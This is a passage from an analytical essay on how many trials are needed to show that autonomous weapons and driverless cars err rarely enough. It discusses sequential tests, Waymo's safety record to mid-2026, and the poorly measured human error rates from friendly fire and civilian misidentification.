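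Sequential tests let testers check the results after every trial without this problem. The testers pick two failure rates to compare, usually the limit and a lower rate they hope the weapon achieves. After each trial, they calculate how probable the results so far are under each rate. They accept the weapon if the results are 20 times more probable under the lower rate, reject it if they are 20 times more probable under the limit, and otherwise run another trial. This keeps both the chance of accepting a weapon that fails at the limit and the chance of rejecting one that fails at the lower rate at or below 5%.

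For example, suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the better rate is 1 in 100,000. The testers accept the weapon if it completes about 33,300 trials without a failure. One failure postpones acceptance to about 58,900 trials, and the testers reject the weapon if a second failure occurs within the first 17,900. A weapon whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 has a 72% chance of reaching 33,300 trials without a failure, and its test lasts about 42,000 trials on average. A fixed-length test that keeps both risks below 5% needs 63,000 trials, so the sequential test takes about a third fewer on average.

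The sequential test saves much less on bad weapons. If a weapon fails once in 1,000 trials, the sequential test will typically end at the second failure, around trial 2,000. But testers running a fixed test that allows two failures can also stop early, at the third failure, around trial 3,000.

No sequential test at 95% confidence can accept a weapon before about 3/p trials, because with fewer trials a weapon whose failure rate is exactly the limit p would have more than a 5% chance of showing no failures. A sequential test reduces the testing needed to allow for a few failures, but the counts in the first table remain the minimum.

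A sequential test can also take longer than a fixed one. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, from the British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, reproduces a standard plan for distinguishing a system at its error limit from one with half that error rate, with about a 10% risk of mistaking either for the other. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a weapon would pass after 44,000 failure-free trials, but the test could run to 206,000 trials if failures occurred. A fixed test with similar risks would take about 170,000 to 180,000. The sequential test tends to be longer when the weapon's true error rate lies between the two rates, because the results then take longer to favour one over the other.

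Nobody knows beforehand how long the test will last, which makes it awkward to budget for. SE Goldmine's *Test Duration*, a summary of the US military's reliability test handbook, advises planning for the maximum length. A programme that does so will probably use fewer trials than it budgeted for, but it still has to find the money for all of them.

Some newer methods do not require testers to choose a better rate in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper confidence bound that stays valid whenever testers stop. The bound applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next case will show a type of failure the testers have never seen.

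### What a 95% bound does not mean

The 95% describes the testing method, not the probability that a particular weapon meets the limit, but people easily confuse the two. Even Ladkin (2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*), who is otherwise careful about the conditions for such tests, describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question.

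Suppose militaries test 100 weapon designs against a limit of one failure in 10,000 trials, giving each design 30,000 trials and allowing no failures. Ninety of the designs are just worse than the limit, and the other ten fail once in a million trials. On average, about 4.5 of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with 9.7 of the good ones. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore bad, although every test was done properly at 95% confidence. If most of the designs had been good, that share would be far smaller. Bayesian methods include such prior knowledge in the calculation.

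The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. If one weapon has had 30,000 clean trials and another has had 3,000, the second has a bound ten times higher, but it may be just as good or better. A commander who picks the first weapon because he treats the bounds as failure rates is choosing it only because it was tested more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later predictions and decisions.

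After 30,000 clean trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three on the average number of failures in the next 30,000, but the actual number can be higher, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) explain in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 35% chance of four or more failures. As a limit on the actual number, three has only about 87.5% to 93.75% confidence, and Tuyl and colleagues suggest using four instead.

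### What the formula assumes

All these figures depend on conditions that the formula itself cannot check. Ladkin insists that they must hold strictly, and gives the example of a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. They switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. For a weapon, the conditions are:

- The failure rate stays the same throughout the test, so nobody changes the weapon or its software partway through.
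- The trials are independent, because 1,000 trials that tend to succeed or fail together are worth fewer than 1,000 separate ones.
- The trials come from the conditions of use, with each kind of situation as common in the test as it will be in war.
- The testers notice every failure, including any that another fault hides.

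## The test-mileage argument for automated cars and where it fits weapons

The argument that testing cannot prove very low failure rates is older than the debate about AI in weapons. Two NASA engineers made it about flight-control software in 1993, and two RAND Corporation researchers made a similar case about self-driving cars in 2016. Driverless taxis have since covered about as many miles as RAND's simplest test requires, so the argument can now be checked against their record.

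### Flight-control software

Designers of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have usually aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system that just meets the strictest figure over ten hours would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit would take about three times as long as these average waits, with no failures during the test.

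Butler and Finelli argue that software has a failure probability because its inputs arrive more or less at random, so its failures do too. This holds even though a program does not wear out and either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. The same is true of a target recogniser, whose mistakes depend on what happens to come into view.

The reliability growth model was one possible shortcut. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then extrapolate from the record to estimate the latest version's reliability. If this worked, a repair would no longer reset the count of clean trials to zero. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut this probability by a factor of about four, and the program would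 meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the trend continued far beyond the data.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests can't run much faster than real time. But if a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to see a failure within 16 days. This could matter for weapons, because some of them make few decisions to fire. Testers would still need a huge supply of realistic inputs and the right answer to each one. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer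 than producing it.

Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in a trillion runs, or once in 90 million hours at one run per second. Testers could then check each version with a few million runs and calculate the system's failure rate by multiplication.

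Butler and Finelli object that nobody has good grounds for assuming independence. Electronic parts with separate power supplies and shielding may well fail independently, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people can make the same mistake. Without independence, the voting system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can show that an assumption of independence is wrong, but it cannot confirm the assumption for very reliable systems. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failures.

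This objection applies directly to a weapon that fires only when two target recognisers agree. If each makes a certain mistake on 1 in 1,000 objects, multiplying the two rates, as engineers do for the safeguards in a fuze, gives a combined rate of 1 in a million. But if developers trained both on the same pictures, the second might repeat 1 in 10 of the first one's mistakes, and the true combined rate would be 1 in 10,000.

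However, Butler and Finelli's conclusion covers only failure rates below one in ten million hours. They call rates between that and one in 1,000 hours "moderate", and a reasonable limit for many weapons might fall in this range. Patriot's two friendly shootdowns in 2003 came to about one per 22,000 hours of deployment. To show a rate ten times lower, testers would need about 650,000 error-free hours, which 60 fire units could provide in about 15 months. An army could run a test that long, but it would be harder to make the test conditions resemble a war.

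### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the death rate on US roads as their main benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, so human driving falls just inside the moderate range.

They asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than the benchmark. They also asked how far the cars would have to drive for testers to measure the rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. To convert miles into years, they imagined 100 cars driving day and night all year at 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year.

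| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

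The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. For the second row, testers need to see about 96 deaths, because a count must reach (1.96/0.2)² before its 95% margin of error shrinks to 20%. At the human rate, that many deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The test in the third row has a 5% chance of passing cars that are only as safe as human drivers and an 80% chance of passing cars that are 20% safer.

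The 11 billion miles depend heavily on the cars being 20% safer than people. If they were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. But the requirement falls quickly as the cars get safer. By exact calculation, cars that halved the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles for a similar test, and cars ten times safer than people would need about 435 million. The amount of testing a weapon needs also depends heavily on how much safer it is.

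Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the required mileage low. They treat the rates for human drivers as known, although the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. The journal version, *Driving to safety* (2016), appears to make the same argument. Its abstract gives the same range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and also concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

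### Injuries, crashes and staged release

One reply is to measure injuries as well as deaths. The table shows about 70 reported injuries for every death, so evidence about injuries arrives about 70 times sooner. A fleet could show within months that it injures fewer people than human drivers do, and it would be surprising if a car that avoided most injuries killed as many people as human drivers.

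This assumes that injuries and deaths are related in the same way for automated cars as for human drivers, which may not be true. A car could be excellent at avoiding low-speed bumps but occasionally fail to see a lorry across a fast road. Its injury record would then make it look safer than it is. A weapon's minor errors may likewise be a poor guide to its catastrophic ones.

Another reply is that some of the miles can come after release. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has done something like this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 they drove about 39 million in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By March 2026 Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, roughly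 ten times as fast as RAND's imaginary fleet. At that rate, the distance that would take RAND's fleet 12.5 years would take Waymo about 16 months.

The drawback is that the public shares the road with cars whose safety nobody has yet shown. Supporters answer that waiting also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people. Waymo cites a later RAND study that found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. But a bad early failure may end a developer's programme. Uber's ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023.

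Statisticians can also combine the same mileage with cautious prior assumptions about the car, a method known as conservative Bayesian inference.

### The driverless record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance in RAND's first answer. It has not passed that test, because the test allows no deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that Waymo cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was probably a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car.

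Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the average American record of about one death per 80 million miles. Two crashes are far too few to support that conclusion, because they are consistent with any rate from about a seventh of the human average to more than four times it. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas this calculation counts a whole death against Waymo even when another vehicle was involved, as it is in most crashes.

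Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who often criticises the industry's safety claims, told Zipper that a clear comparison might take about 2 billion miles. That is close to what exact calculation gives for cars that halve the death rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would get there in late 2034, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. (In an earlier post, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, had estimated about 20 years without a single death at the rate of deployment then.)

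Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show a difference in less severe outcomes. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same miles in the same areas. Even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is very unlikely to exceed 15% of the human rate. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

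Waymo produced these figures itself, but other studies have found similar results. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement in collisions at intersections. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, released a preprint in July 2026. They read reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the sample was 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and that results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where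 there were few miles of data.

Zipper's headline says that nobody knows whether robotaxis are safer, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says the opposite, based largely on the rate of serious injuries. Both have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. The Argument seems clearly right about injuries, at least on the city streets where Waymo has done most of its driving, but the question of deaths is still open. If Waymo's definitions cover both of the fatal crashes that Zipper counted, then two of its roughly three "serious injury or worse" crashes were fatal. This may be chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that deaths will fall by the same 95%.

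A weaker objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But crashes in which an airbag goes off have also fallen by 82%, and an airbag goes off whether or not the car is occupied.

Software updates are a more serious problem. Waymo's total pools many versions of its software, although a new version could be much better or worse than the last. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo would then have to keep one version in service for about 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles. Injury rates could be checked far sooner. Over the miles Waymo drives in a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, would have about three, so a version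 no better than human drivers would probably stand out within a week or two. But a version could still have a new fault that kills someone once in 50 million miles, and nobody would notice for months.

### Where weapons differ from cars

Driverless taxis work in peacetime, so every mile they drive is a trial under the conditions of use, but most weapons do their real job only in war. Some weapons can still build up something like this mileage beforehand. An air-defence radar tracks friendly aircraft all the time, and its crew could record what the software would have fired at. The 2,000 hypothetical drones, which each examine 50 objects a day, could fly without warheads over ordinary traffic and examine 3 million objects in a month. If the drones made no wrong decisions and the objects counted as independent trials, that would be enough to show a rate of at most one wrong decision per million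 objects.

This would be well worth doing, but someone would have to check what the 3 million objects really were. A month of peacetime traffic on roads or around airports also might never produce anything like the false missile track that led to the Patriot shootdown of an F-18.

Crashes also leave better records than strikes do. US regulators require companies to report driverless crashes, and the other driver, the police and the insurers usually know about them too. Reporting mileage is voluntary, so comparisons of crash rates cover only the operators that publish it, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out. The Chinese service Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver by February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), but the Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders can learn very little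 from that driving.

In the error data available, weapons are much closer to Apollo Go than to Waymo. If a munition hits the wrong truck behind enemy lines, the side that fired it may never find out, and a government that does find out may have reasons to keep quiet. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill would help count the errors, but calculating an error rate would also require a measure of use equivalent to mileage.

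Even with a complete record of a weapon's errors, there would be no human rate to compare it with, like the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for driving, because nobody has measured how often soldiers make comparable mistakes. Other drivers also hardly ever try to make a driverless car fail, while an enemy has every reason to keep trying to make a weapon fail. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Most were the fault of other drivers, but only one looked deliberate (an SUV cut in front of a Waymo and reversed into it twice).

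Automated cars that run the same software can fail together, and a swarm of identical munitions could have the same weakness, with worse results. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymos froze at intersections. In April 2026 Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Adding up the miles each car had driven safely would not have made either failure obvious.

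Cars and many weapons also have a cautious option when the software is uncertain, since a car can stop and a munition can hold its fire. This option is not always safe. Understanding AI found that when Waymos contributed to crashes, they had nearly always been too cautious, for instance by stopping in the wrong place. A ship's gun that holds its fire too often will let a missile through. For a munition hunting tanks, however, passing up a real target usually does much less harm than striking a wrong one, so its designers can make it more cautious than a taxi.

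The best argument for the weapons is that commanders can confine some of them to small areas and short periods. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so even a tiny death rate per mile means thousands of deaths. A gun that defends a ship might be in automatic mode for only a few hours per deployment, with perhaps 100 objects in range. Testers would need 58 clean trials for each object, the same ratio as for a whole war, so about 5,800 trials would be enough to show a 95% chance of no catastrophic error. Confinement can also rule out some errors altogether, such as hitting a school when the munition cannot leave an empty stretch of sea.

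Relying on a boundary works only if the weapon stays inside it. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and a car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The munition that may have hit Kirana Hills after running out of fuel would be a military example. A programme that relies on a boundary therefore also has to test the boundary. Those tests should be fairly cheap, because testers can repeatedly fly unarmed munitions near the edge of the permitted area, with low fuel, strong winds and a jammed GPS signal, and see whether any cross it.

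## Comparing weapon error rates with human error rates that were never measured

The number of trials needed depends on the maximum error rate chosen, such as one in 10,000 engagements. One popular proposal is to measure how often soldiers make catastrophic engagement errors and require an autonomous weapon to make them less often. Nobody has a reliable figure for soldiers, and even if one existed, the comparison would take a great many engagements.

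### The better-than-human standard

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, was an early advocate of this standard. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he conceded that robots would never behave perfectly in battle but was convinced they could behave better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it may eventually have better sensors and combine information from more sources. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their violations.

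These are mostly predictions about machines that did not yet exist. Arkin's evidence about people is firmer, but much of it concerns cruelty rather than mistakes. In a 2006 military survey, about 10% of US soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated noncombatants, for instance by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. A weapon that never gets angry would not do that, but it could still mistake a bus for a tank.

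*‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, told a roundtable in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some instances. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons [Book excerpt]* (2026), Kendall treats the present legal standard as the minimum and suggests a higher one for machines. A designated official would be responsible for testing whether a weapon complies, much as officials now certify aircraft as airworthy. But the law requires reasonable judgments made in good faith, as the Lieber Institute article explains. That standard doesn't specify an error rate, so testers cannot check whether a weapon errs, for example, half as often as the law allows.

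In a 2018 report for CNA, a research centre that analyses US military operations, Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, proposed that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people or things they should not. He argues that if the autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the "feasible precautions" that the law of war requires of attackers.

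Some critics reject the standard altogether. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that it relies on a controversial moral theory that judges actions essentially by their consequences. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill could still object to a weapon with a low error rate.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, raises a more practical objection in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or structured airspace, but argues that close ground combat requires judging intent, which AI cannot do. A child crouching by a road might be playing or planting a bomb. Ramos's own experience gives some support to both sides. In 2009 his snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two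 Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he still wants a person to decide.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who measure machines against an idealised human soldier. His objection seems fair, but Arkin's argument has the opposite weakness, since it compares real soldiers with an idealised robot. Data on real soldiers and real robots would avoid the problem if everyone agreed on which humans to measure.

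### Which human?

Ramos was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight when he gave the order. Steinweg, a US Army colonel, reports in the 1994 paper *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* that lack of sleep begins to affect performance significantly after 18 to 24 hours of continuous operations. Performance then falls by about 25% for each further day awake. Judgment declines before manual skill, so exhausted soldiers can still load and fire efficiently while choosing targets less well. A weapon might easily make fewer errors than exhausted soldiers but more than the same soldiers after a night's sleep.

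A trained air-defence crew in a ship's control room would be a very different benchmark, although such crews also make terrible mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

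Arkin says a probable factor was "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore or distort information that doesn't fit what they already believe. Software that read the altitude would not have made this mistake. But in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software misclassified the aircraft and the crews failed to correct it, so it is risky to generalise from Flight 655. Flight 655 is also only one error. To calculate an error rate, an analyst would need to know how many airliners similar crews had tracked and correctly left alone.

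The choice that matters most to an official may be between an autonomous weapon and the same weapon with a person supervising it. Suppose the weapon alone has an error rate m, the supervisor stops a share s of its errors, and the supervisor's own mistakes add errors at a rate a. Then

supervised error rate = m(1 − s) + a

Suppose a weapon alone errs once in 20,000 engagements, and a supervisor stops half of those errors without adding any. Together they err once in 40,000 engagements. Removing the supervisor would double the error rate, although the weapon would still err half as often as an unaided soldier who errs once in 10,000. The weapon does better alone only if the supervisor adds more errors than they prevent.

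Human error rates can differ widely even between broadly similar jobs. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, quotes a finding by Lewis that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010–2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by crewed aircraft. People made the decisions in both cases, though some of the difference may come from the missions rather than the operators. An autonomous weapon with one-fifth of the drone crews' rate would still have been twice as likely to cause civilian casualties as the crewed aircraft.

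### Friendly fire

Armies might be expected to have good data on friendly fire, since they count their own dead and wounded. But the experts disagree about even the basic figure. Charles Shrader, a US Army officer who examined 269 incidents, estimated in 1982 that friendly fire caused less than 2% of casualties. Steinweg argued that the true share was 10–15% through most of the twentieth century, relying largely on surveys in which medical staff had investigated individual wounds. All but the last of these figures come from Steinweg, and the last comes from CNA:

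| Campaign | US casualties examined | Share due to friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, Second World War | 363 | 13–14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,788 | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% |
| Panama, 1989 | 333 | 13% of killed, 5–12% of wounded |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 17% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 109 | 17% |

The Vietnam figure is based on the assumption that only Americans fired American weapons, although the Viet Cong had captured some. The other figures have gaps too, but the official records behind the lower estimate are probably worse. According to Steinweg, the Army had no clear requirement to report friendly fire before 1985, and in most records every wound was listed as caused by the enemy. Shrader himself warned that commanders might be reluctant to report incidents that would damage their reputations. Salon (2009) quotes this warning and a 1993 congressional study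 that suggested 15–20% "may be the norm".

Better research has not settled the dispute. In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the military historian Christopher Lawrence wrote that he knew of no definitive study since the Second World War. His correspondent Dermot Rooney cited a Canadian study that attributed 7% to 21% of casualties in one Allied offensive in 1945 to friendly artillery alone.

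Even an accurate figure for the share of casualties caused by friendly fire would not be an error rate because, like Patriot's errors per engagement, it depends on what the enemy does. In the Gulf War, friendly fire killed or wounded 107 Americans, and the Iraqis killed or wounded another 506. Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003) attributed the high share largely to the low number of American casualties. In the extreme case, the 1943 invasion of the Aleutian island of Kiska, the Japanese had already left, so by Steinweg's account friendly fire caused all the casualties, 28 dead and 50 wounded.

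The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, part of a US Army newsletter, divides instead by all the casualties American forces inflicted in the Gulf War, which it puts at 20,000 or more. That gives about 0.5% rather than 17%. Steinweg objects that this denominator includes Iraqis bombed 200 miles behind the lines, far from any American soldier who might have been hit by mistake.

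Neither denominator is a count of decisions to fire. The newsletter lists 15 friendly-fire incidents involving the Army. That would be one incident per 10,000 engagements if American ground forces had 150,000 engagements, but one per 1,000 if they had 15,000.

Training exercises give something closer to an error rate per decision. At the National Training Center in California, soldiers fight mock battles with lasers, and computers match shots to targets. In data from 1986 to 1990, about 11% of shots were aimed at friendly forces, ranging from 5.6% in defence to 25.4% in deliberate attacks. The Center for Army Lessons Learned cautions that the computers captured only a fraction of all engagements. It also describes a RAND study of artillery in 116 mock battles, in which 3.6% of fire missions hit friendly forces.

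Errors in mock battles do no physical harm, so soldiers may be quicker to fire than in real ones. But 11% is about 1,000 times higher than one in 10,000, and real combat would have to be very different from mock battles for the error rate to fall that far. The RAND researchers also found that half of the vehicle crews that fired on their own side could have avoided it if they had known where neighbouring units were. Giving crews better maps might therefore lower the human error rate used as the benchmark more than improving their judgment would.

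### Civilians mistaken for fighters

Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA. In 2011, an attack in Kunar province killed one girl and wounded four while they were cutting grass with sickles for their animals. Soldiers had seen four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, near a position from which the soldiers had been attacked before. One figure seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and the commander approved the attack.

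In Uruzgan the year before, image analysts watching a drone's video had noticed children with a convoy, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. As at Minab, some of the necessary information existed but did not reach the people making the decision.

These cases show that a human decision to fire is not a reliable safeguard, but they can't be used to work out how often people make such mistakes, because the "half" is again a share of casualties. To find a rate, an analyst would also need to count the times soldiers watched people digging and correctly left them alone.

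Even the number of strikes is hard to establish. Small Wars Journal counts 26,227 US airstrikes in Afghanistan from 2014 to 2021, but says that the public database omitted at least 456 strikes in 2016. Civilian deaths are also disputed. The US-led coalition against Islamic State said it had killed 1,139 civilians over about four years, and PBS NewsHour's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* questioned how it had reached that figure.

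The measured human error rate will be too low if errors go unreported and too high if strikes go unrecorded. Suppose soldiers err once in 10,000 engagements but only one error in five is reported. Their apparent error rate is one in 50,000. A weapon that errs once in 20,000 engagements, with every error recorded, will appear to err two and a half times as often as the soldiers, although it actually errs half as often.

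### Shoot/don't-shoot experiments

Experiments usually present people with armed and unarmed figures and record whether they shoot, so researchers know who was armed and can count every decision. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, studied 24 people on a military close-combat course. Each cleared a building containing role players, using real weapons with non-lethal ammunition. Before the training, six fired on an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two fired on one who was passive. With so few people, the result for the aggressive person is consistent with a true rate between about 10% and 47%.

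Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024), in *Heart rate of fire*, used a Marine Corps shooting simulator, but their 18 participants were volunteers from the community around an air base, not a sample of soldiers. Participants shot a non-hostile person in 18% of the usable scenarios that contained one (74 of 409). The rate is 25% (74 of 297) if one counts only the scenarios in which the participant fired.

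Police have done little better. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 34 of about 122 participants made at least one lethal-force error in a single realistic scenario, and 25 of those 34 shot a bystander who had suddenly pointed a phone. Police cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* decided correctly only 67–68% of the time before training. Afterwards, cadets taught where to look reached 96%, and a comparison group reached 88%. A weapon could therefore make fewer errors than the cadets did before this training but more than they did afterwards.

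These experiments can show what makes people shoot the wrong person, but their error rates are poor estimates of how often soldiers do so, because the researchers choose hard cases on purpose. In the simulator study, the designers required participants to shoot in 25 of 32 scenarios to build up a strong urge to fire. A drill in *Examining cognition in action* had 25 armed figures and five unarmed ones, each of which appeared for one second. Most people a soldier meets are not armed attackers. An 18% error rate against non-hostile people would mean that a patrol killed or wounded 18 of every 100 villagers it passed.

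### How many engagements a comparison takes

Suppose soldiers were known to make exactly one catastrophic error in 10,000 engagements, and a new weapon made half as many. How many engagements would testers need to show that the weapon is better?

Call the human rate h, the weapon's rate m and the number of engagements n. A weapon no better than the soldiers would make nh errors on average. If errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation is √(nh). For 95% confidence that the weapon is better, its count must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below nh. Testers also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a weapon with rate m will pass. For that, its own average, nm, must lie a further 0.842 of its own standard deviations below the passing mark:

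nh − nm = 1.645√(nh) + 0.842√(nm)

Dividing by √n and solving gives

n = [(1.645√h + 0.842√m) / (h − m)]²

If soldiers' error rate (h) is 0.0001 and the weapon's (m) is 0.00005, the test needs about 200,000 engagements (n), or about 194,000 by an exact calculation. Over 200,000 engagements, soldiers would make about 20 errors and the weapon about 10, and the weapon would pass if it made no more than 12. The test has to be this large because testers must distinguish 10 errors from 20, and both counts vary by chance.

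If testers have to measure the human error rate too, the number of errors they count among soldiers also varies by chance. They then need about 370,000 engagements by soldiers and 370,000 by the weapon, each about 28 times the number of targets that US and Israeli forces struck in the first month of the war on Iran.

In practice the human rate is much less certain than this. Suppose one in 10,000 is only a best guess, and the true rate could be ten times higher or lower:

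| True human rate | A weapon that errs once in 20,000 engagements is | Engagements needed to show that a weapon errs half as often as humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 times better | about 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | twice as good | about 200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | five times worse | about 2 million |

More testing of a weapon cannot show whether it errs less often than soldiers do, because the soldiers' error rate was never measured. Even if testers knew that the weapon's error rate was exactly one in 20,000, they could not tell whether it was 20 times better than soldiers or five times worse. A cautious official could require the weapon to beat the lowest plausible human rate, one in 100,000, but it would then almost certainly fail, even if it were much better than the soldiers it replaced.

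If people err on 11% of shots, as the training-centre data suggest, testers would need only about 170 independent shots to show that a weapon erring half as often was better. Advocates of autonomous weapons could therefore benefit greatly from measuring human error properly. But a weapon that aimed 5% of its shots at its own side would err less often than people and still be unacceptable to most commanders, which suggests that "better than human" is too weak a standard for some tasks.

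### The same average, but worse disasters

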